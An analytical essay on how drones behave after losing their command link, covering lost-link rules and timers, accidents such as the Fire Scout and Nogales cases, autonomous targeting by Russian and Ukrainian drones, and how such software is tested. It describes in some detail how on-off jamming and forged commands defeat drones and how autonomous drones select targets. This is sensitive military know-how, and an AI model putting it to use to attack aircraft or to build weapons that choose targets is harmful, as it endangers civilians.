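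An enemy can exploit any fixed rule for retreating, but retracing the outbound path has the fewest other drawbacks. The drone has already flown that path without hitting anything, the pilot knows where it goes, and the link worked along most of it. A detour might save a few minutes, but it would take the drone over unchecked ground while nobody could stop it.

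## Choosing what the drone does after the link is lost

A drone that has returned to where it last received orders may still receive nothing. It can't hover there indefinitely, because hovering drains the battery and takes up airspace. The pilot can no longer decide what it does next, so the drone must either follow a rule set before the flight or rely on its on-board software to choose. Whoever set the rule could not know how the flight would go, and the software has no information about the flight's purpose.

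*A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) calls planning a drone's movements after communication fails a major challenge. Much of the work it cites on the subject is about placing relays and planning routes so that drones stay connected, which doesn't help once the link is lost.

### The usual rules

| Rule | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
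| Hover, or circle if the drone has fixed wings | The link drops for a few seconds | A steady jammer covers the area, so the battery runs down there |
| Climb | A hill or building blocks the signal | Crewed aircraft are overhead |
| Return to the last good signal | The drone's position caused the failure | An enemy can switch the jamming on and off |
| Return home | The battery is sufficient and the way is clear | The home position is wrong, or an enemy follows the drone to its pilot |
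| Land at once | The ground below is empty | The drone is over a road, a crowd, water or enemy troops |
| Continue the plan | The pilot programmed the whole route in advance | Something on the route has changed since take-off |

Continuing the mission is often sensible for a drone mapping a field. The drone was not using the pilot's orders, and turning back at every dropout would waste the flight.

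No single lost-link procedure suits every flight, so a Topcon manual for one survey drone instructs the pilot to choose among three each time the drone is switched on. In one of them, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height flies straight home at its current height. A drone at 25 metres would hit a 30-metre building on the way. The pilot can see the building and choose another procedure.

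The pilot cannot foresee everything that matters, though. In the running example, the drone is 10 km from the pilot and flies at 20 metres per second, so getting home takes 8 minutes 20 seconds in still air. A headwind of 10 metres per second doubles that. The drone's computer can compare the flight time with the remaining battery life and land early if the drone cannot get home. The drone makes this decision itself, but it is mostly arithmetic, and a tester can check it.

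A similar check might have saved a 25 kg helicopter in Australia. The ATSB's accident report, *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), describes how the helicopter lost its link over a beach at Ballina after about seven minutes of manual flight. It headed for its programmed home position and did not respond to the joystick, and searchers never found it. While preparing the map, the pilot had given one reference point a northern-hemisphere latitude, which was the ground station's default. That put "home" in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km north.

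The pilot reported that two people had checked every waypoint before the flight. The helicopter could fly for an hour at most, so software that compared the distance home with the helicopter's endurance could have blocked the takeoff.

*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) criticizes this rule more broadly. A search of online threads found that "return to home" was the most common cause of drones flying away. That is weak evidence, because owners rarely post about the times their drone came home safely.

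Designers can also combine the rules. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone hovers if it loses communication temporarily and returns to base if the loss is permanent. If it also loses the ability to navigate, it makes an emergency landing by itself. If it cannot land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. The first two rules are difficult to apply because the drone can measure how long the link has been lost but cannot tell whether the loss is temporary.

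### How long to wait before calling the link lost

Many drones detect a lost link with a heartbeat, a short message that the ground station sends at regular intervals to show that the link works. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, gives an example. After three seconds without a heartbeat, the drone flies to a rally point chosen before take-off. It circles there and tries to regain contact for five seconds without a break. If it fails, it returns to its launch point and the mission ends.

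A short timer causes false alarms. Suppose the ground station sends one heartbeat a second and interference destroys one in ten at random. Three in a row will go missing about 1.6 times in a 30-minute flight, so a three-second timer would usually interrupt the flight at least once. A five-second timer would do so about once in 60 flights.

Real outages are less random than this. If a ridge blocks the signal for 20 seconds, even a five-second timer would turn the drone back 15 seconds before the link returned. A 25-second timer would keep the drone on course until the link returned, but after a permanent loss the drone would fly 500 metres before responding, which is too far if an airport boundary is 300 metres ahead.

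The wait should also depend on whether a pilot was steering the drone by hand when the link failed. A drone on a programmed route can follow it for a while without new commands. A drone under manual control has only the pilot's last command to follow, which may have been to descend. This probably explains why the Ballina helicopter had a 10-second timer for automatic flight and a 2-second timer for manual flight. The ATSB says that the helicopter turned for home after 2 seconds, but elsewhere in its report gives the interval as 30 seconds and does not explain the difference.

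The drone's timer measures only the uplink. If the downlink alone fails, heartbeats keep arriving and the lost-link rule never starts, even though the pilot can see nothing. The pilot then has to order the drone home, or trigger the rule by switching off the ground transmitter. A U.S. Air Force Predator did not return to base after its downlink failed, and investigators did not find the wreck or the cause.

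### The Fire Scout flight toward Washington

A sensible rule for lost links doesn't help if the software fails to execute it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), its programming should have brought it back to base. Instead, it flew northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

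The helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says there were no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. The helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington when the operators regained control by switching to another ground station. A Navy spokesman told CBS News, in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, that this took about 20 minutes, while Security Magazine cites Navy spokesmen as saying it took half an hour.

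The Navy blamed a "software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". It restricted Fire Scout operations and developed a software fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on an Aviation Week report, adds that a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start and made the aircraft abandon it. That detail is second-hand but plausible. Designers have to specify what happens when an order arrives halfway through the switch to the lost-link rule. One safe option is for the drone to keep following the rule until the link has been steady for several seconds.

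The aircraft did at least use its transponder, the device that identifies it on air traffic controllers' screens, to signal to them that it had lost communications.

### When people do not know the rule

A fixed rule's main advantage is that everyone can predict what the drone will do. That predictability was missing when a Predator B patrolling the border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. The pilot's console had frozen, and he moved control to a second one without following the checklist. A lever on the second console was set to shut off the fuel, so the engine stopped.

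According to an investigators' account in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground data terminal so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure. It began flying the programmed route, but without engine power it sank too low for radio contact. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

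*Safety Recommendation* (2007), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, a rule meant for a lost link was used to respond to an engine failure. Because the drone could not restart the engine on its own, cutting the link made a restart impossible.

Each lost-link route was a loop that the drone would fly until the link returned or the fuel ran out, since it could not land by itself. The NTSB found no standard, safety-based method for choosing the loops and too little effort to keep them away from people and property. Pilots did not know which way the aircraft would first turn. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the flight moved to an area that required a higher one. The operator had also changed some routes without telling air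 traffic control.

Air traffic controllers need to know what a drone will do after it loses its link, because the pilot can no longer turn it and they have to move other aircraft out of its way. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that procedures differ between manufacturers and operators, which makes drones harder to predict.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued a notice to controllers about lost links, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), and added it to its main air traffic order in 2017. According to a copy of the instructions on a controllers' website, *UNMANNED AIRCRAFT SYSTEMS (UAS) LOST LINK*, a lost-link procedure should give at least the drone's route, altitudes and circling points, and how people will communicate. It should also name places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible.

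In an FAA simulation, controllers rated lost-link procedures effective when these were adapted from the published instrument procedures that crewed aircraft fly. The ratings are opinions, but they come from the people who would have to manage the traffic.

Controllers also need time to respond when a drone loses its link between airports. *Validation of UAS Contingency En Route HITL Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger et al., 2020) investigated how much time they need. A Predator B flying at 220 knots covers almost 7 km a minute. If it keeps to its known course for a minute before turning, the controller can use that minute to clear its path. This favours a longer timer for a Predator B than for a small drone near a building.

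The standards agency RTCA has published DO-400, common guidance for lost links. It becomes official only if the FAA adopts it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. A broader US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight went to regulatory review on 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

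### On-off jamming and false commands

In war, the enemy can exploit the same predictability. Secret, the Ukrainian officer whose unit jams Russian drones, told the Kyiv Independent that some drones keep flying when jammed and others turn back to where they last had a stable signal. With drones that turn back, his unit jams them until they retreat, stops jamming until they come forward again, and repeats this until they run out of fuel.

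Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and the jammer alternates a minute of jamming with a minute of silence. The drone flies 1.2 km back, then 1.2 km forward, and is where it started after two minutes. A drone with 30 minutes of battery would do this 15 times before falling, and the jammer would need to transmit only half the time.

Secret's unit also sent false commands while posing as the drone's pilot. For a time it exploited a command that told the drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone disconnected from its real controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

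This is one officer's account of his own unit's success, and he does not say how many drones it brought down by either method. But both methods are plausible, and neither requires the enemy to break the drone's software. The on-off method relies on the drone behaving as its designers intended.

The false command is easier to guard against. The pilot's station can calculate a code from each order and a secret key that only the station and the drone hold, and send the code with the order. The drone rejects any order without a valid code. Each order also needs a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it later. A drone that has disconnected from its controller should start its lost-link rule immediately, so that it heads home instead of to the ground if it fails to reconnect.

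These codes are no defence against on-off jamming, which sends the drone no orders at all.

### Whether an adaptive rule would do better

An enemy who knows that a drone turns back when jammed can use jamming to make it turn back. The enemy may learn the rule by watching a few flights or examining a captured drone. A more flexible rule would make the drone's response harder to predict, but it may let the enemy trigger a different action.

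*DesCert* includes a simple form of flexibility, a strike counter. After three strikes, the drone treats the link as unreliable and returns to its launch point. If each lost link counts as a strike, on-off jamming can no longer hold the drone in place until its battery is empty. But an enemy could then end the mission with three bursts of just over three seconds each, about 10 seconds of jamming instead of 15 minutes, though the owner would keep the drone. That is a good trade-off for an expensive camera drone, which can fly again tomorrow, unless somebody needs its pictures today.

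The drone could also choose at random. If it were equally likely to turn back or continue to the next waypoint at each burst of jamming, only one drone in 16 would turn back four times in a row, so the jamming crew could not count on holding it back. Air traffic controllers could not predict its path either, so this method suits a battlefield much better than shared airspace. Even on a battlefield, the drone should choose only among routes the pilot has approved, since friendly aircraft may be using the others.

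More ambitious software might try to distinguish jamming from terrain by comparing where the link fails. A ridge should block the link at the same place each time, so if the link fails at one place and works there a minute later, a jammer is more likely. But an enemy who knows that the drone makes this comparison can switch the jammer on only when the drone reaches a particular spot, and the jamming will look like a ridge.

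Software that learns to fly around jammed areas has a similar weakness. Secret says that Russian drones began avoiding his position after his unit installed its equipment. He does not say whether people or software changed the routes, but the detours helped his unit by using up the drones' range. An enemy with two jammers could also leave a gap between them to draw drones over its guns.

A battery limit is harder to exploit. In the running example, the flight home from 10 km takes 8 minutes 20 seconds in still air. The drone could follow its usual rule until 12 minutes of battery remain, then fly home even if the link returns, unless the pilot confirms a different order. On-off jamming could still waste the flight, but it would no longer bring down the drone by draining its battery. This protection doesn't work for a one-way attack drone, which has nowhere to return to.

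## Continuing toward a target without the pilot

A one-way attack drone carries its warhead wherever it comes down, so whoever sets its lost-link rule decides what it may destroy while nobody can stop it.

Suppose the drone in the running example is armed, and the pilot wants to destroy the truck that carries the jammer. The pilot's orders stop reaching the drone when it is 6 km out and still has 6 km to go. At 20 metres per second, the rest of the flight takes five minutes. The video still works, so the pilot could watch a bus pull up beside the truck and be unable to divert the drone.

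What the drone can do in those five minutes depends on what a person has already chosen.

| | What a person chooses | What the drone does without the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | One object, seen on the video | Keeps flying toward that object |
| **Preset flight** | A place, before take-off | Finds its way there |
| **Search** | An area and a kind of object | Looks for something that seems to match, and attacks it |

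People call all three "autonomous", which makes claims about them hard to compare. The word is especially loose in Ukraine, where the armed forces use it for almost any unmanned system, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Tracking an object the pilot chose

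With on-board target tracking, the pilot flies the drone until a vehicle appears on the video, confirms that it is the target and hands control to the software. The software typically flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. In one widely used system, the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

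Tracking works well against short-range jammers. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can select the target from a kilometre away, before the drone enters the jammed area. Tracking also helps when nobody is jamming. A hill can block the signal as the drone descends. Pilots may also face a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

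Tracking would not solve the problem in the running example, because the jammer cuts the pilot's uplink 6 km from the truck and software can lock onto a target from only about 1 km away in combat, or 2 km in the best conditions. A 25-watt transmitter, or a command link slowed to 1/25 of its data rate, would keep the uplink working until the drone was 2 km away, which in the best conditions is just close enough for the pilot to choose the target and the software to lock onto it. Otherwise, the drone could reach the truck only by flying a preset route or searching for it. A better radio can therefore let a person keep choosing the target.

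### How much tracking improves the odds

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Its evidence is that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed these figures were correct. The interviewees know the fighting well, but some of them make the systems, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of flights.

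The study sums up the improvement as "three to four times", which doesn't match its own ranges. Success rates rise by a factor of 3.5 if they go from 20% to 70%, and by a factor of eight if they go from 10% to 80%. The midpoints give a factor of five. "Three to four" fits only if manual control succeeds about 20% of the time, but the study's claim that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine implies a manual success rate of only 11 to 13%.

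The size of the improvement depends even more on which pilots are used for comparison. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% with tracking is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs. Tracking therefore seems to help most where skilled pilots are scarce, as they are in Ukraine.

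It is also unclear what counted as a success. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike a tank but may miss the weak spot that would destroy it. If the interviewees counted only flights in which the pilot had already locked onto a target, the higher figure would leave out every drone lost before that point.

The improvement from tracking is probably real and large, but it doesn't measure resistance to jamming alone. Tracking also makes up for poor piloting, delay, hills and moving targets, and the figures combine all of these. They don't show how well software chooses a target either, because a person had already chosen it.

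Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar could confirm such guidance on only 10,000, though she told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted it on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025.

### Flying to a preset place

Preset flights are an old idea. A Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (November 2026), points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below with stored images in the 1980s.

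Ukraine's long-range drones use a similar method to cross a 60 km strip of Russian jamming along the border. CSIS describes routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked Russian oil refineries, receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission. When CSIS did its research, a person still mostly flew the Lyutyi's final approach by hand.

People can think about a preset target for weeks before the launch, but they may have no chance to reconsider afterwards. A flight of 1,250 km at 320 km/h takes almost four hours. A refinery will still be there when the drone arrives, but a night shift or a ceasefire may have started.

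The drone can also reach the wrong place. Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă* lists the weaknesses of camera navigation: bad weather, poor light, changes in the landscape and poor reference images. A drone that mistakes its position may hit an apartment block even if its software has not selected any target.

### Searching for a target in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building next to it and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that nobody had been steering the drone. They believe that operators sent it to the petrol station, where its software picked the exact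 target, probably propane tanks.

The drone had no antennas for remote control, but that alone proves little because a drone on a preset flight doesn't need them either. Specialists recovered stronger evidence, images and code, from an unencrypted module. They concluded that the makers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. The Times's reporters also saw two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. These are better evidence of what Russia was building than of what happened on 6 July.

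Bondar said that, if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In March 2025 she had told Breaking Defense, "We're very far from killer robots." Dubow (2026) is also cautious, writing in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that it "may be the first case" for Russia, although the title is less careful. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives the same account of the attack. Both articles rely on the Times, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

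If the account is right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose a point within it, which is close to a preset flight. If the same software searched a whole city, it would make nearly the entire choice of target. The size of the search area therefore matters as much as whether the drone searches at all.

### The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026

*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Russia was using mesh networks to guide camera-equipped long-range attack drones onto precise targets in Kyiv. In early November Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described a new jamming "dome" over the capital against remotely controlled jet-powered Shaheds. UNN's *Киев защитили специальным «куполом» от реактивных «шахедов»* reported that those attacks had paused and that Russia was looking for new solutions.

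On 2 December Russian drones struck Kyiv throughout the day, damaging the German embassy and burning cars near the National Opera. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reported at least nine dead and 49 injured, and later reports put the death toll at ten. Beskrestnov wrote on Facebook that one dome now blocked satellite guidance and another radio control, so Russia was attacking the city "practically 'at random'" using the drones' autonomous guidance.

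He didn't specify in his post what that guidance does, and other reports point to different systems. In UA.News' *Flash explained why Russian "Shahids" are reaching Kyiv*, Beskrestnov names Susanin, which navigates by camera, and calls it imperfect and inaccurate. Drones that relied on it alone would fly preset routes and miss their targets.

Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, relays a Financial Times report about target-detection software. In that report, Beskrestnov explains that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere. The latter hardly counts as guidance, since it turns a failed attack into an attack on whatever is below.

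Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says that some Gerans, the Russian versions of the Shahed, are fully autonomous and others combine autonomy with remote control, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. Russia may therefore have used several kinds of guidance on the same day. These reports do not establish which kind steered the drones that killed people on 2 December.

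The phrase "at random" may also be too strong. Lee sees the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to risk killing diplomats. This suggests that someone was choosing at least the district. Beskrestnov knows Ukraine's jamming systems well, but he was also answering a public that wanted to know why drones were getting through. He adds in Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* that all the effective missiles for shooting down the drones are imported.

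Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports another explanation. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and argues that Russia is using the city to test its guidance software. Daylight would suit camera-based guidance, but Luzghin infers Russia's motive from the pattern of attacks.

Jamming did not make the drones harmless, whichever system Russia used. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) cites Beskrestnov's warning that electronic warfare can neither shoot down these drones nor redirect them. A jammer that protects a ministry may therefore cause a drone to hit the apartments next door instead.

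A drone that searches until its fuel runs out could be dangerous for a long time. According to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, the jet-powered Geran-5 has a declared range of about 1,000 km, and Russia launches it about 400 km from Kyiv. On those figures, it would reach Kyiv with enough fuel for another 600 km, so it could search for 60 to 80 minutes at its cruising speed of 450 to 600 km/h.

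### What resistance to jamming justifies

The military case for on-board autonomy starts with jammers, which tend to surround the targets most worth attacking. A drone that needs its pilot until impact will fail where it matters most, unless it trails an optical fibre. If a drone loses contact with its pilot 200 metres short of the target, its explosives will still come down somewhere, and it seems better for them to hit the vehicle a person chose than a random spot nearby. Fewer failed attacks also mean fewer launches, which gives the enemy less time to find and kill the pilots.

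Supporters can add that nobody can recall an artillery shell, and armies have accepted that for centuries. This is a good argument for tracking because, at 20 metres per second, a drone covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in 5 to 50 seconds, about as long as many shells are in the air. The person who chose the target therefore saw it less than a minute before impact.

The comparison doesn't apply to a drone that searches for its target, because the person who launches it doesn't know what it will hit, whereas a gunner knows where the shell is going. The jamming-resistance argument shows that the drone will reach the area and attack something, but it gives no reason to think the software will choose the target well.

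Lee says that automatic target recognition produces many false positives and should never operate without a person, because of the danger to civilians. Even fairly accurate software can select mostly wrong targets when real ones are rare. Suppose an area contains 500 vehicles, of which 10 are military. The software recognises nine of the 10 but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in 20 for a military one. It will select nine military vehicles and about 25 civilian ones, so nearly three quarters of its selections are wrong. A pilot who looked at all 34 could reject most of the mistakes.

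An attacker may accept frequent errors. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that Russia could make up for software that was wrong 25% of the time by sending more drones. At that rate, 15 of 60 drones attacking a city would hit something other than the intended kind of target. The attacker would lose 15 cheap drones, but those strikes would harm the people who live there.

People make mistakes too, and both armies use inflatable tanks to mislead them. CSIS says software can recognise decoys that fool the human eye, although developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy's tricks change. Having a person approve each target does not always help much. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite work by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, who found that operators may trust the software's suggestions over their own judgement. Operators also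 have less time to check each suggestion when the suggestions come faster.

Tracking avoids most of these errors because the software only has to follow an object, though it could still switch to a similar truck alongside. It has more trouble when the situation changes, such as when a soldier drops his weapon and raises his hands, or a child runs up to the vehicle. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away, but the software would keep following the same target.

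Designers could preserve the pilot's power to call off an attack by making the drone break off whenever it loses the link, but a cheap jammer would then protect any target. For an attack to continue despite jamming, the drone has to treat the pilot's silence as consent. That consent is still fairly meaningful after 20 seconds of tracking, because the pilot has just seen the target, but less so after an hour of searching, because the pilot has never seen the target the drone finds.

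### Whether an on-board radio leads to this

Letting software choose a radio channel doesn't logically commit an army to letting it choose a route and then a target, though critics of on-board decisions worry that one will lead to the next. Software is given the choice of channel because mistakes do little harm and the pilot is often too slow. Neither reason applies to choosing whom to attack, since a mistake is permanent and a person could often have made the choice before take-off.

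A better radio can make the later steps less necessary. According to CSIS, the American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated them. Its newer model resists jamming, and Ukrainian units use it mainly for reconnaissance. Shield AI's V-BAT drones also relied at first on frequency hopping, band changes and more powerful links to counter jamming, rather than on full autonomy.

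Later in 2024, a V-BAT flew 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the battery's position for a rocket strike. By then the drone carried Hivemind, which worked out the drone's own position without satellite navigation. Software helped the drone get there and stay in contact, but people still made the decision to fire.

There is better evidence that software for tracking targets leads to software that searches for them. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes tracking software, told CSIS that tracking was the first of five steps toward full autonomy. The third is automatic target selection, and the company hopes that pilots will eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. CSIS says that many Ukrainian companies are taking a similar approach, although in early 2025 the armed forces still had people decide whether to attack.

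Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN go further and argue that current systems are one step from full autonomy and that the obstacle is no longer technical. They say a drone that can already find, classify and follow an object only needs permission to attack it. That may be too optimistic about the software, given the errors Lee describes, but an army that accepts those errors could quickly give drones that permission.

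The events in Kyiv suggest that losing a radio link can push an army to let drones continue toward a target without a pilot. Russia had a link that let people aim precisely, Ukraine jammed it, and within about a month Beskrestnov was describing attacks that used autonomous guidance. This sequence depends heavily on one adviser's account, and Russia had begun developing such guidance years earlier. But if the account is right, a radio that could have kept the link would have reduced the pressure to use autonomous guidance.

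The critics' worry is more justified when people accept the radio for the wrong reason. If they let a drone change channels because they believe it must always be able to carry on when the pilot is silent, they have accepted a principle that also covers an attack. Lettin​g it change channels because mistakes do little harm doesn't commit them to any view about weapons.

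## Testing whether on-board decisions can be relied on

A commander may let a drone change its own channel because mistakes do little harm, but still needs to know how often it makes them. The error rate matters more for a change of route or a lost-link rule, where one mistake can mean losing the aircraft. Testers usually estimate it in stages, from simulations that cost almost nothing to flights against a real jammer.

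### From simulation to a live jammer

AERPAW, a wireless research site in North Carolina, gives its users a digital twin, a software copy of the outdoor site. According to *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025), the twin runs the site's real software and simulates only the drones' frames, the radios and the signal's path between them. The site can run several hundred copies of the twin at once. With 300 copies, 10,000 half-hour flights would take less than 17 hours, even if the drone's software cannot run faster than real time.

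Simulated flights are good at exposing errors of logic, such as a drone and a ground station each waiting for the other to change channel, but they cannot expose a weakness to conditions the simulation leaves out. Hossen, Dickerson and colleagues explain in *Collection* (2026) that AERPAW's digital twin models a direct signal and one reflection from the ground, with no fading and no hardware faults. A radio could do well in the twin and still struggle with the fast fading of a real flight. One way to check a twin, used in *ACHEM* (2026), is to run the same mobile-network software in it and outdoors, then compare the signal-to-noise ratios.

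The next stage replays recorded interference to the software to test whether its detector copes with real signals. But a recording cannot react when the radio changes channel, so a radio that does well in this test may still do badly against a jammer that follows it. Developers can also tune their software to recordings they have already seen. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires testers to withhold a separate set of test data from developers and to include unfamiliar conditions in it.

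In a laboratory, testers can connect the real radios by cable and add a jammer without disrupting radios outside. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) lists delay, sensor noise and slow actuators among the problems that real hardware reveals. Delay matters most for a radio. A radio that changes channel every 500 microseconds, but whose software needs 600 to choose the next one, may work in a simulation that pauses during the calculation and then fail in the laboratory. Because the cables bypass the antennas, these tests don't show how the drone's banking affects the signal.

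Flight tests include the antennas, which earlier tests leave out. Testers should fly without jamming first, or they won't know which failures the jammer caused. *StormWave* (2026) describes a portable interference source that its developers tried on the ground and between aircraft. The source can repeat the same interference on demand, so testers can expose two radios to the same attack.

Switching off a receiver is a much weaker test than jamming it. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes a simulated drone that navigates without satellite positioning after the team disabled its position inputs. The team acknowledges that it did not test physical jamming or spoofing. Spoofing is harder for the software to notice than a disabled receiver because a spoofed receiver reports a wrong position instead of none.

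Safety systems can also hide failures. Masrur, Özdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Collection*, describe a filter at AERPAW that blocks any command that would take a drone outside its permitted area. A tester should count each blocked command as a software error, even though the drone came to no harm.

Outdoor flights are scarce even without a jammer. Hossen's team ran a student competition in which each drone had 500 seconds to collect data from four base stations. The drone's software decided where to fly and which station to use. Fifteen teams flew 45 missions in the twin, and 11 of those teams then flew 33 missions outdoors with the same code. The published data include only flights that completed the mission with intact records, so researchers get clean measurements but can't calculate a failure rate.

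### What to measure, and against whom

No single number describes how well a drone copes with jamming. At least five are worth recording.

| Measure | What the tester records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore the link | Seconds from the first missing order to the next one the drone accepts | The average looks good if it leaves out links that never came back |
| Share of time connected | Share of the flight in which orders arrive on time | At 99%, a 30-minute flight loses 18 seconds, which could be 18 short gaps or one long one |
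| Wrong switches | Moves away from a usable channel, or to a worse one | The tester needs a log of what the jammer was doing |
| Mission completed | Whether the flight did its job | An easy mission hides a poor link |
| Harm to others | Other users' lost packets, and near misses with other aircraft | It looks like zero if nobody monitors the other users |

A drone can score perfectly on the first three by never leaving home, so testers have to report all five together.

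Tests should compare on-board software with a pilot who has the same radio, antennas and signal display and faces the same jammer. Comparing it with a pilot on a poor link is unfair, because the difference in results may come entirely from the radio. Tests should also compare the software with a drone that follows a simple fixed rule, such as switching frequencies at random and retracing its path if commands stop arriving.

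Suppose a pilot with an old radio completes 40% of missions under jamming, and software with a new radio completes 80%. If the same pilot completes 75% with the new radio, the radio accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points and the software for only five. The smaller difference also takes far more flights to detect. A tester needs about 23 flights with each setup for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,100 with each for the same chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%.

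Neither the simulation by Grekhov and colleagues nor the CSIS figures for target tracking allow a comparison this clean. The paper on the simulated drone without satellite positioning acknowledges that, without matched comparisons, it cannot show whether its design is better than any other.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the software gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. It could still fail about once in 100 flights. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

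**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%**

Dividing 3 by the number of trials completed without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even if all 33 outdoor flights in the student competition had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been nearly 9%.

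Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the decision. A radio that picks a bad channel once in 100 attempts is probably fine. But if a lost-link rule fails that often, and an operator's drones lose their links 1,000 times a year, a drone will go astray about ten times a year.

The trials also have to be independent, so a large number of samples doesn't necessarily make a large test. Masrur's team collected roughly 300,000 samples outdoors, but from only 15 runs, at about 30 samples a second. Samples taken so close together mostly repeat one another. Simulated runs can repeat one another too, because running one scenario 300 times with identical settings may produce the same result each time.

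A 1% bound on the failure rate from 300 flights over flat farmland applies only to flat farmland, so testers have to vary the conditions. They can't cover every combination. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and threats could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

### When half the alarms are false

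A jamming detector that is right in 99% of cases can still be wrong in half of its alarms. Suppose jamming is present in 1% of the 3,600 one-second intervals in an hour, or 36 intervals. A detector with 99% sensitivity will raise about 36 true alarms. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will raise about 36 false alarms in the other 3,564 intervals.

The same detector looks far better on a test range. If the jammer is on half the time, the detector raises 1,782 true alarms an hour and only 18 false ones, so 99 alarms in 100 are correct. Testers should report the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, so that operators can work out what share of alarms would be correct on flights where jamming is rare.

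A radio can probably tolerate 36 needless channel changes an hour, but a drone that turned back each time would make little progress. Waiting for alarms in two consecutive seconds would delay the response by one second but cut false alarms to about one every three hours, if each is independent of the last. However, a nearby phone that transmits for ten seconds could set off the detector ten times in a row.

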